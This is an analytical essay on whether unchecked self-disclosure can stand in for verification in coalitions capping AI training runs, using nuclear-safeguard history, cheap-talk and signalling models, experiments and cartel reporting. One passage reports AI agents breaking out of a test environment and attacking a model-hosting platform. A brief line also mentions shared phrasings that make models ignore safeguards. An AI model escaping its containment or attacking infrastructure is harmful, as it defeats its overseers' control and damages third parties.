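# Can Self-Disclosure Replace Verification in International Coalitions?

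## What self-disclosure is and how it differs from verification

Self-disclosure is information that a coalition member gives the other members about its own conduct. Verification is the process by which the others check that information against evidence the member does not fully control. States have combined the two for decades in arms control and nuclear safety. The companies that build advanced AI and the governments that oversee them now have to decide how much of each they need.

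Suppose the governments in a coalition have agreed to start no AI training run above a certain size, such as 10^27 FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. At the end of the quarter, one member writes to the others that it has started no run above the limit. Nobody may enter its data centres, read its power meters or question its engineers. The other members have to decide how far to believe the letter and whether to keep holding back their own runs because of it.

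The case is invented, but similar proposals exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a group of states that caps the size of AI training runs. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic (a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models), called for slower growth in what AI models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of his proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the computing power used in training among the things he suggested developers might jointly limit.

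### Forms of disclosure, and what verification adds

The quarterly letter is a declaration, a formal statement of what a member holds or does, usually made on a schedule. A notification is a narrower statement that a particular event will happen or has happened, such as a developer's message to its government just before a large run. A briefing is a confidential account for chosen recipients, often without the evidence behind it. All of these are unchecked disclosures as long as the recipients have no independent way to test them.

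Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification broadly, as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. This includes satellite surveillance and spying as well as invited inspections. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the tasks of verification as detecting violations, deterring them and letting members demonstrate their compliance. People tend to forget the last task, but honest members want verification too, because without it others can't tell an honest disclosure from a false one.

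In practice, self-disclosure and verification overlap, because most verification begins with a disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power first report on it in confidence, and a verifier then checks the reports. The question of whether self-disclosure can replace verification is therefore about when a coalition can safely stop after the first step. Sometimes states intend to stop there, as with confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as exchanging data, meant to reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's capabilities. Harack and colleagues note that these measures are not intended to be verifiable.

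### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can contain false information, or it can leave something out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Richard Hooper, who had managed the reform of its inspection system, described the older practice in a piece for the agency (2003). Inspectors checked that a state's opening list of nuclear material was correct, then went from site to site balancing the accounts. They tacitly assumed that the list was complete. The method worked well for declared material, but the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed that it could do little about material and sites that a state had never declared.

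Inspectors now also check whether a state's whole account is consistent with its imports, operating records, satellite pictures, scientific papers and environmental samples, and they investigate any discrepancies. The IAEA (2013) describes checking both correctness and completeness as its right and obligation under its comprehensive agreements with states. Checking completeness still depends heavily on the state's cooperation. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process, which ended well. North Korea cooperated at first but less so as problems surfaced, and in 2003 Hooper reported that the agency could draw no conclusion about whether the country's initial report was complete.

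The letter about training runs is awkward to check because it declares no runs whose size anyone could measure. Its accuracy therefore depends entirely on whether it is complete. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. By March 2003, about 120 states had, or would soon have, a special arrangement for countries that declare little or no nuclear material, and Hooper observed that in these cases correctness and completeness amount to the same thing. Harack and colleagues explain that such negative claims are hard to support because a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it has no hidden team.

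The framework of Baker and colleagues suggests four ways a member could get around the ceiling. It could declare a run but understate its size, report an oversized run honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach, leave out a run in a data centre the others know about, or use a data centre they have never heard of. The letter alone does not prevent any of these. A sensible violator would pick the one least likely to be discovered, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

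### What recipients use disclosure for

So far, the letter has been used to show that a member follows a rule. Members also disclose information to warn each other and to share lessons, and an error has different consequences for the recipient in each case.

When reports are meant to show compliance, a false report does the most damage. The recipient keeps restraining itself while the sender pulls ahead, and may not find out until the sender's lead is large. Baker and colleagues treat fear of such one-sided restraint as the main reason states may refuse to limit their AI programmes at all. A missing report does less harm because everyone can see that it is missing. The other states cannot tell whether the cause is a breach or a slow ministry, but they can ask, and an agreement can define failure to answer as a breach in itself.

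A missing warning usually does more harm than a false one. An example is a warning about an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its intended limits. In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Every hour without a warning hurts the potential targets of such an attack, and they can't tell that a warning is missing until the harm arrives. A false alarm wastes a night's work and some patience, but repeated false alarms are serious because people stop reacting. Broad reporting rules can have the same effect even when everyone reports honestly. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that loose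 definitions of an incident can bury serious reports under trivial ones.

Lessons are the easiest disclosures to test. If one developer tells another that a certain form of words gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the second developer can quickly try the words on its own model, without having to trust the sender. A false or careless lesson wastes engineering time and, at worst, spreads a defective safeguard to several companies. When a developer doesn't share a lesson, others repeat its mistake, usually without ever learning that they could have avoided it. Some lessons are harder to test. An account of why a company's internal controls failed may depend on facts that only the company has.

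Harack and colleagues group possible AI agreements along similar lines and assess whether each group can be verified. They judge that states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. They consider rules on the computations inside data centres unverifiable today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They give only a "maybe" on whether the joint detection of computational emergencies could be verified even after five years. A single answer on whether to trust self-disclosure would hide these differences.

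### Allies, commercial rivals and strategic rivals

How well self-disclosure works also depends heavily on who is in the coalition. Close allies share adversaries and exchange information on many subjects, so a member caught lying about one subject risks losing the exchanges on the others. Allies keep some secrets from each other, but they rarely expect an ally to exploit a temporary weakness.

Commercial rivals compete for customers, but they share the same courts and often the same government, which gives them some protection against outright fraud. Six US companies with this protection, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still did not rely on self-disclosure alone. In September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, they are to meet regularly on safety standards and have an outside party assess their safety practices, according to the Center for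 AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Amodei's proposal likewise begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing, employee-like access to a developer.

Strategic rivals must consider that the other side might use an advantage in war. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their US-Chinese coalition because the parties do not trust each other. But the same distrust makes verification hard to agree to, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, an inspector who comes to count chips may also learn where a military keeps them. The governments that most need proof from each other therefore also have the strongest reasons to withhold it,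 so a coalition among them is the most likely to have to rely on self-disclosure alone.

### When a report counts as evidence

An unverified report informs its recipients only if a member that breaks the rule would be less likely to send it than a member that follows the rule. The report's tone, letterhead and amount of detail matter only to the extent that they affect this difference.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts figures on this. Suppose that before the letter arrives the other members think there is a 70% chance that the sender complies. Suppose also that every complying member sends an "all clear", and call the share of violators that send one too *v*. The chance that the sender complies, given its all clear, is then

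0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × *v*)

If violators always send the letter, *v* is 1 and the estimate stays at 70%. If half of them send it, the estimate rises to 0.7 / 0.85, or about 82%. If only a tenth do, it rises to 0.7 / 0.73, or about 96%.

The starting estimate also matters, and it depends on the type of coalition. In the table below, 95% might stand for a close ally and 30% for a strategic rival, though both figures are only illustrations.

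| Estimate before the letter | All violators send it | Half send it | A tenth send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% |

An ally's letter declaring compliance changes little because there was already little doubt that the ally complied. A rival's compliance is more in doubt, so its letter could change a great deal, but only if most violators don't send one. A rival with much to gain from cheating is unlikely to be deterred by having to lie in a letter.

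A missing disclosure is also evidence. It would prove a violation if compliant members always sent one, but some forget. Suppose one in ten compliant members forgets and half of violators send a disclosure. If the initial estimate is a 70% chance that a member is complying, a missing disclosure lowers it to about 32%. That is a reason to call the member, but hardly a reason to end the agreement.

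In real cases, nobody knows *v*. Counting only deliberate liars would underestimate it, because some violators do not know they are violating. A government may report in good faith that no run above the ceiling has begun on its territory when one of its companies has started one without telling it.

### The case for checking and the case for candour

Several governments already require developers to document and report what their AI systems can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, holds in its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that such self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. Reliable checks inside the chips themselves would take years to build and install, and expert opinion on whether hardware checks could work between states ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In the meantime,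 the board would begin with other techniques, including self-reporting. It also describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computers, which has different records, confirms the notification before giving access.

Defenders of voluntary sharing worry that checking makes people disclose less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share certain safety information, argues that such exchanges quickly lose their value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. Companies will limit what they share if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The forum does not directly discuss demands for proof, but its argument extends to them, since logs that would convince a partner would also help a lawyer suing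 the company. The forum's members are the companies that stricter duties would burden, but the incentive it describes is real, because an engineer who expects every admission to lead to an audit will admit less.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different uses of disclosure. The board is concerned with claims that a developer has a reason to slant, such as how capable a system is or whether it has passed its tests. The forum is concerned mainly with flaws and threats that recipients can often examine themselves. A regulator who demanded proof of every near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) would probably hear of fewer of them. But a government would be asking its rivals to take a far larger risk if it used the need for candour to justify sending them an unchecked letter about its training runs.

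## What a single unchecked statement can convey

The quarterly letter about training runs is what economists call cheap talk. It takes a few minutes to write, it binds nobody, and its recipients can't test it, so a violator has no obvious reason to hesitate before sending it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be worth something, contrary to the common view. Listeners act on what they are told, so a speaker who would suffer when they act on a falsehood has a reason to tell the truth.

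Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer thinks the two equally likely and can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she will tell the employer her true ability, and the employer can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and the employer would struggle to notice poor work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she claims high ability either way and the employer learns nothing.

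When a developer reports a flaw in software that every member uses, the others can usually believe it. The developer wants them to believe in the flaw if it is real, and gains little by sending them after one that doesn't exist. The compliance letter is more like the application for the better-paid job. A member that has broken the ceiling wants the others to think it has complied, just as a compliant member does. Every violator therefore sends the letter, and the others learn nothing from it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes a similar point about AI developers' public commitments to behave ethically. These commitments can't signal good intent on their own, because that would require a robust link between making the commitment and acting on it.

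### How coarse an honest report must be

Many reports fall between these extremes. Suppose a developer reports how safe a planned run is, and the coalition then decides how lightly to supervise it. The developer wants somewhat lighter supervision than the run needs, but it doesn't want the coalition to miss a serious danger that could hurt the developer too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender in this position can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

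Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, derives a simple version of their model that gives exact numbers. In this version, the run's true safety *s* is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows *s* and reports to the coalition, which then chooses how much freedom *y* to give the run. The coalition wants *y* to equal *s*, and its loss is (*y* − *s*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The developer wants *y* to equal *s* + *b*, where *b* is the amount by which it wants the coalition to overrate the run, and its loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)².

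Let *b* be 0.05. If the coalition took exact figures at face value, a developer with a run at 0.50 would report 0.55. If the coalition learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would report 0.60. No fixed discount works, because the developer can always add it back.

A small number of grades can work where exact figures fail. Suppose the coalition responds to each grade with the midpoint of the range that the grade covers. Developers will grade themselves honestly if a developer whose run lies exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the grades on either side. Call three successive boundaries *a*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ and *a*ₙ₊₁. The developer at *a*ₙ would like the coalition to choose *a*ₙ + *b*, so this point must be equally far from the two midpoints:

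(*a*ₙ + *b*) − (*a*ₙ₋₁ + *a*ₙ)/2 = (*a*ₙ + *a*ₙ₊₁)/2 − (*a*ₙ + *b*)

Rearranging gives

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each grade must be wider than the grade below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 when *b* is 1/20. If the lowest of three grades has width *w*, the others have widths *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. The three must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the boundaries lie near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth grade would have width *w* + 0.6, and the four widths could add up to 1 only if *w* were negative, so a developer with this bias can credibly report at most three grades.

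By the same calculation, *N* grades are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so even two grades require *b* below 1/4. The table's last column gives the share of the coalition's expected squared error that the best possible report removes, compared with no report.

| Desired exaggeration (*b*) | Most grades possible | Boundaries | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
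| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Developers report their grades honestly because claiming a higher grade would raise the coalition's choice too far. For example, a developer with a run at 0.45 would like the coalition to choose 0.50. If it honestly reports the middle grade, the coalition chooses 0.30, which is 0.20 too low for the developer. If it reports the top grade, the coalition chooses 0.73, which is 0.23 too high. The honest report brings the coalition closer to the developer's preferred choice, so the developer tells the truth.

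The grades are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so low reports are more precise than high ones. With *b* at 1/20, a report in the lowest grade places the run within a band 0.13 wide, while the top grade covers more than half the scale. A coalition can't use unchecked reports from this developer to distinguish a run at 0.6 from one at 0.9, whatever form it designs, because both fall in the top grade.

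The ceiling of 1/4 also depends on how much the coalition already knows. If it knew beforehand that the run's safety lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a desired exaggeration of 0.05 would be a quarter of the remaining range, and the report would convey nothing. Unchecked reports can therefore help with rough sorting but fail on finer questions. The model also assumes that the coalition knows *b*, but real members have to guess each other's motives, and a strategic rival's *b* could easily be above the ceiling.

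These grades are the best case. The model also always allows an outcome in which the coalition ignores every report and the developer, knowing this, reports at random. Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners normally start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky cites later work that supports the more informative outcome. One argument for the informative outcome is that a developer with the worst possible run should be believed when it says so, because no developer with a better run wants to pass for the worst.

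The developer also loses from its own bias. Its expected loss is the coalition's remaining error plus *b*², or about 0.018 with three grades. If the coalition knew the truth, the developer's loss would be 0.0025, about a seventh as much. A mildly biased developer would therefore gain from a cheap and reliable check on itself.

A party whose ratings aren't credible can sometimes still make a credible comparison. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who cares only that the buyer buys one of them. The seller can't credibly praise either good by itself, but has no reason to misreport which is better, and that report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that wants the coalition to approve one of two proposed runs, and doesn't care which, could credibly name the safer one. This result is fragile, because even a slight preference for one run could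 determine which one the developer names.

### Promises to cooperate

Besides reporting existing facts, coalition members announce intentions, such as "we will start no run above the ceiling next quarter if you do the same". Such a promise can change the speaker's own incentives, since the others may respond to it. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listeners believed it. They call it self-signaling if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want the listeners to believe it.

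Two colleagues who want to eat together and don't much care where can rely on talk, because "I'm going to Eatery 2" passes both tests. A promise to cooperate passes neither test in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If every coalition member would rather exceed the ceiling whatever the others do, their promises can't help them.

The difficult case lies between the two. The game theorist Robert Aumann described it in 1990, and Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. The numbers are their payoffs, with Artemis's first.

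| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis expects Calliope to hunt stag, she prefers to hunt stag too, since 9 is more than 8, so her promise to do so is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then catches 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise either way, and Aumann concluded that Calliope should learn nothing from it. Hunting stag is also a large risk for Calliope. If *p* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope expects 9*p* from the stag and 7 + *p* from rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 7/8.

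Aumann's objection applies to the cap on training runs whenever a member that secretly breaks the cap gains from the others' restraint. Such a member would be even more eager than an honest one to promise compliance. The objection would not apply if a member planning a large run did not care whether the others trained too, or preferred that they did, but that is unlikely when members are racing for a lead.

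Farrell and Rabin "see the force" of the argument but suspect that talk would still do a lot to get the hunters to hunt stag. They compare it with an invitation to collude on prices. A firm wants its rival to cut output whether or not it means to cut its own, so by Aumann's reasoning the invitation should be harmless. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such talk among competitors, and Farrell and Rabin say that experiments generally support this caution. They add that in repeated dealings the promise can become self-signaling if the punishment for breaking it is severe enough that a cheat would have done better never to propose the deal. Their reply is a judgement about how people behave, and it does not refute Aumann's logic for a one-off promise between purely self-interested members.

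### How often people lie when lying pays

In the laboratory, people tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, tested this in a setting close to a coalition's. They put 96 students into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player had one token, worth 70 cents, to keep or put into a group fund. Each token in the fund paid every member of the group either 1.1 tokens or nothing, with equal odds, and players learned which only after deciding.

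Before deciding, each player saw a private signal, High or Low, that was right 80% of the time. Each then sent the other two a message, also High or Low. The players never saw each other's signals, so they could not be certain that someone had lied. A selfish player who expects the others to listen should always send High, because that encourages them to contribute and carries no penalty. The others should foresee this, ignore the messages and keep their tokens.

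The players did neither. After a High signal, 98% of messages were true, and after a Low signal, when lying might benefit the sender, 89% were. Of the 96 players, 75 told the truth in all ten rounds. Players also believed the messages they received. Most contributed when at least two of three pieces of information (their own signal and the two messages) were favourable, even if their own signal was unfavourable. Communication improved decisions most when a player's own signal was wrong.

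Players had little to gain from lying, however. A player with a Low signal gained from a lie only if the signal was wrong and the other two players' signals disagreed, so that the message changed their decisions. Cox and Stoddard put the expected gain at about 14% of a token, or ten cents. They then raised it in two further versions of the game. In one, the fund paid either 0.8 or 0.3 per token, so a liar profited from the others' contributions at both rates, and the expected gain rose to about 26%. In the other, the signals were right only 70% of the time, and the expected gain rose to about 28%. Players with a Low signal told the truth significantly less often in both versions. Messages still influenced contributions, but communication helped less, and cooperation tended to decline over the rounds.

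Another version kept the original game's payoffs and changed only the procedure, asking 24 players to decide in advance what they would report after each possible signal. These players were substantially less truthful than those in the original game. A ministry that decides what to report before it knows the quarter's facts may resemble them more than it resembles players who had just seen a signal.

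Cox and Stoddard roughly doubled a very small temptation to lie, and honesty fell. Their students were playing for cents, so the results are a poor guide to how often a government would lie about its most valuable AI project. The direction of the effect is more useful, because a secret training run offers a far larger temptation.

Earlier experiments that Cox and Stoddard review are consistent with these results. Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people lied less often than pure selfishness would predict, but lied more when they gained more from it or when it hurt the listener less. He and two colleagues later found that some people always tell the truth, some always lie and some lie only when the incentive is high. A coalition usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and colleagues, players with inconvenient information often sent vague messages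 when the rules allowed them. A reporting form that accepts "no significant runs" also allows its senders to be vague.

The results on promises are mixed. Free conversation, face to face or by chat, raised contributions in several experiments. When Olivier Bochet and Louis Putterman limited players to stating a number or making a set promise, neither increased contributions. Contributions rose when players could also punish each other, because breaking a promise then carried a penalty. A quarterly form letter is more like a set promise than a conversation.

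### Admissions that cost something

If talk fails because liars lose nothing by lying, a member can try to earn trust with a disclosure that an untrustworthy member would lose too much by making. Suppose disclosing lowers a member's payoff by *c*, and being trusted raises it by *T* for a trustworthy member and *E* for an exploiter. Trustworthy members will disclose and exploiters won't if *c* is less than *T* and more than *E*. With *T* at 10 and *E* at 6, only trustworthy members will make a disclosure that lowers their payoff by 8, so in the model, recipients who see it can be sure the sender is trustworthy.

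The method fails when the exploiter's prize is much larger. If *E* is 30, both members disclose when the cost is below 10, only the exploiter does when it is between 10 and 30, and neither does when it is above 30. No cost deters the exploiter without also deterring the trustworthy member, and between 10 and 30 disclosure is misleading because only the exploiter discloses. A hidden run that promised a decisive military lead could be such a prize. Rosenstock raises a related difficulty for companies, which is that cheap signals need not reflect any change in behaviour, while expensive ones may be incompatible with competitive success.

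Separation becomes possible again if disclosure harms the exploiter more than the trustworthy member. Suppose members must hand over a complete record of what their computers did during the quarter. A compliant member reveals some trade secrets, a loss of 4, but still comes out ahead with a gain of 10. An exploiter reveals similar secrets, exposes its hidden run and faces penalties, for a total loss of 35, which exceeds its prize of 30. This works only if the record is complete, because an exploiter that can leave out the hidden run loses only 4, like everyone else.

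A member that reports an accidental breach of the ceiling and stops the run gives up something an exploiter would want to keep. But an exploiter might also confess to a small breach to distract from a large one, so an embarrassing memo about a minor overrun is weak evidence that nothing larger is going on. Recipients should compare what the sender gave up by confessing with what it could gain from their trust.

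The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this logic to states that distrust each other. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests his model. Each of two states is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. They meet twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0, and a state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. Benign states get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, and for hostile states these two payoffs are reversed. In the first meeting, all payoffs are multiplied by *α*, which measures how much is at stake in that meeting.

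Let *t* be the chance that the partner is benign, and suppose for now that benign states cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones defect. A hostile state that imitates a benign one loses *α* at the first meeting, because it gets 1 instead of 2 from a benign partner or −1 instead of 0 from a hostile one. In return, a benign partner will trust it at the second meeting, where it can take 2, so its expected gain is 2*t*. A benign state also expects to gain 2*t* from being trusted, but it loses less on average by cooperating at the first meeting. It loses *α* if the partner is hostile and gains *α* if the partner is benign, so its expected loss is *α*(1 − 2*t*).

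When *t* is one third, both types would gain 2/3 from being trusted. By cooperating, the hostile state gives up *α* and the benign state gives up only a third of *α*. Any first meeting with stakes between 2/3 and 2 therefore separates them. Below 2/3, hostile states gain by pretending to be benign, and above 2, benign states won't risk cooperating.

Kydd concluded that benign states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at first. The formulas support this, but the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. If *t* is one in ten, the stakes have to lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and a government would need to judge its rival's payoffs very accurately to choose stakes within that range. The conclusion also depends on the size of the later prize. If a hostile state could take 12 instead of 2 at the second meeting, then with *t* at one third it would expect to gain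 4, which is more than it would have to give up in any first step that a benign state would accept.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. They assigned each player a type and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round's stakes ranged from one fifth to twice those of the second round. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were.

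Cooperation in the first round was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher, as Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in that round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes had been higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

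Benign pairs still failed to cooperate far more often than the model predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was one third, between 60% and 80% of these pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes, although the model predicts that some level of stakes in that range would overcome the low trust. Low initial trust made players less willing to take the first step. For strategic rivals, a costly disclosure is therefore better evidence than a letter, but it may not be enough to start cooperation even between honest governments.

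### What silence means

A member can also disclose nothing. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that recipients should treat silence as bad news. For example, four developers might each hold a safety certificate, with scores of 90, 60, 40 and 10. Each can show its certificate or withhold it, and everyone knows that all four have one.

If the others assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 50, the developers with 90 and 60 would show their certificates. The average of the remaining two is 25, so the developer with 40 would then show its certificate. Only the developer with 10 would have nothing to gain by doing so, and the others could work out its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

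Unravelling depends on the certificates being genuine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that the theory assumes senders can withhold information but can't lie. If the four developers could state their scores without certificates, each would state 90, and recipients would have no reason to treat a silent developer differently from one that stated a score. The argument therefore helps little with the letter about training runs. A compliant member has no certificate to prove that it has no hidden run, so not producing one isn't suspicious.

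Partial proof weakens the argument too. In a laboratory game described in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), a sender held two numbers between 1 and 9 and wanted the receiver to accept an offer. The receiver could see only one of the numbers and should accept only if they added up to at least 11. When senders chose which number to show, they typically showed the higher one and exaggerated the lower. A developer could do the same by publishing an excellent test result for one hazard and offering only assurances about another.

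Letting the receivers choose which number to see did not significantly increase their earnings. Senders still inflated the lower number, and the receivers chose erratically, so they saw the stronger number less often. Some senders, like some of Cox and Stoddard's players, admitted that their numbers were too low even though they gained nothing by admitting it.

Another weakness, which the economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, is that recipients may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose three in four developers have tested a model and can prove the result, while the rest haven't run the test. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as are the scores the untested models would get. A developer with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test.

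At the cut-off, publishing a result earns a developer the same estimate as staying silent. The cut-off here is 1/3, so developers with results above 1/3 publish them and the others stay silent. Half of the silent group are developers with no result, whose average score is 1/2, and half are developers hiding a bad result, whose average is 1/6. The average for the whole group is therefore 1/3, so a developer at the cut-off gets the same estimate either way.

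More generally, if a share *q* of developers have results, the cut-off is √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). It falls to about 0.09 when 99% have results and to zero when all do. A coalition can therefore make silence more informative by requiring every member to run the test and keep the result, even without requiring anyone to publish it. This helps only if members are confident that the others obey the rule, because otherwise a silent member can still plausibly claim that it has not run the test yet.

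Recipients also have to draw the right inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, in line with the theory, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld information. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

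Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and coalition members seldom get much. If a member leaves an item out of its report, the others may not learn for years what it was hiding, or whether it was hiding anything.

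## Repeated reports that members can compare

If every member of a coalition reports each quarter, recipients can compare the reports with one another and with their own observations, and stop cooperating when these conflict. This is the strongest theoretical case for relying on unchecked reports. Economists have developed it mainly for cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. A cartel is a useful model for a coalition of rival states because its agreement is usually illegal, so no member can ask a court to enforce it.

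### How a comparison can expose a cheat

The economist George Stigler described a problem in 1964 in which firms agree on a high price but can secretly offer discounts. No firm sees another's prices or sales, so a firm that has a poor month can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers bought less. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that patient players with different private observations can sustain cooperation by telling each other what they have seen, even if nobody can check the reports. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna applied the idea to Stigler's problem in 2016. They found conditions under which firms that exchange unverifiable sales reports earn nearly as much as a perfect cartel, while firms that don't communicate earn much less.

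In an example with invented figures, firms A and B have agreed on a price, and each has either good or poor sales each month. While both keep to the price, their sales tend to rise and fall together with the market. Both have a good month 45% of the time, both have a poor month 45% of the time, and their months differ 10% of the time. At the end of each month, they report their sales to each other simultaneously. If the reports match, they carry on. If not, they fight a price war that costs each of them *K*.

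Suppose A has kept to the price and had a good month. B has probably had a good month too, so a true report from A will match B's 90% of the time and a false one only 10% of the time. A therefore tells the truth out of self-interest, even though B can't check A's sales.

Now suppose A secretly cuts its price and takes some of B's customers, so that B has a poor month 60% of the time, whatever A's own sales are. A can no longer use its own sales to predict B's report. The best it can do is report a poor month every time, which matches B's report 60% of the time. Cheating therefore raises the risk of a price war from 10% to 40%. The price cut doesn't pay if the extra *g* it earns A is less than 0.3 × *K*.

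Without reports, B would have to rely on its own sales, and it could start a price war after every poor month.

| Trigger for a price war | Risk if A complies | Risk if A cheats | Loss needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reports disagree | 10% | 40% | more than 3.3*g* |
| B has a poor month | 50% | 60% | more than 10*g* |

With reports, a much smaller punishment is enough, and honest firms are punished far less often. It still happens sometimes, because their monthly results can differ by chance and neither firm can prove its innocence.

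The comparison works only if cheating makes the other members' reports harder to predict. The quarterly letter about training runs fails this condition because every compliant member writes "no run above the ceiling", so a violator knows what the others will write and can match it. It would be more useful for members to report facts that at least two of them observe, such as how much computing power each country's companies rented in the others' data centres. A member hiding a run in a rented foreign data centre would then have to guess what the host would report. The comparison would not expose a member that used chips it already owned in its own data centre, because there would be no host's report to match.

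A known total can also expose a lie. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, start with a market in which every firm knows the total amount customers buy. If that is 100,000 tons and one firm reports 10,000 tons less than it sold, the reports add up to only 90,000. The others know someone lied but can't tell who. A punishment that falls on everyone is still enough to keep firms honest if they are patient enough. When firms can't observe total demand, a shortfall might only mean that customers bought less, but Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can still have reason to report truthfully if demand isn't too volatile.

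A coalition that knew how many AI chips manufacturers had shipped could compare that number with the total its members declared in the same way. A gap would show that some chips were missing from the declarations. The coalition still couldn't tell from the total what the declared chips were computing.

### What the sugar refiners told each other

In January 1928, 14 of the 15 cane sugar refiners in the United States formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. They promised to sell only at publicly announced prices, with no secret discounts. Within a year they had doubled a standard measure of how far price exceeds cost. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) reconstructs how the refiners shared information, drawing heavily on notes that Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote for a few colleagues.

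Refiners began sending the institute weekly figures on production, deliveries and stocks. The staff replaced the firms' names with code letters and generally circulated only totals. A refiner could compare the totals with its own figures, and if its market share had fallen, it could suspect a rival of giving secret discounts.

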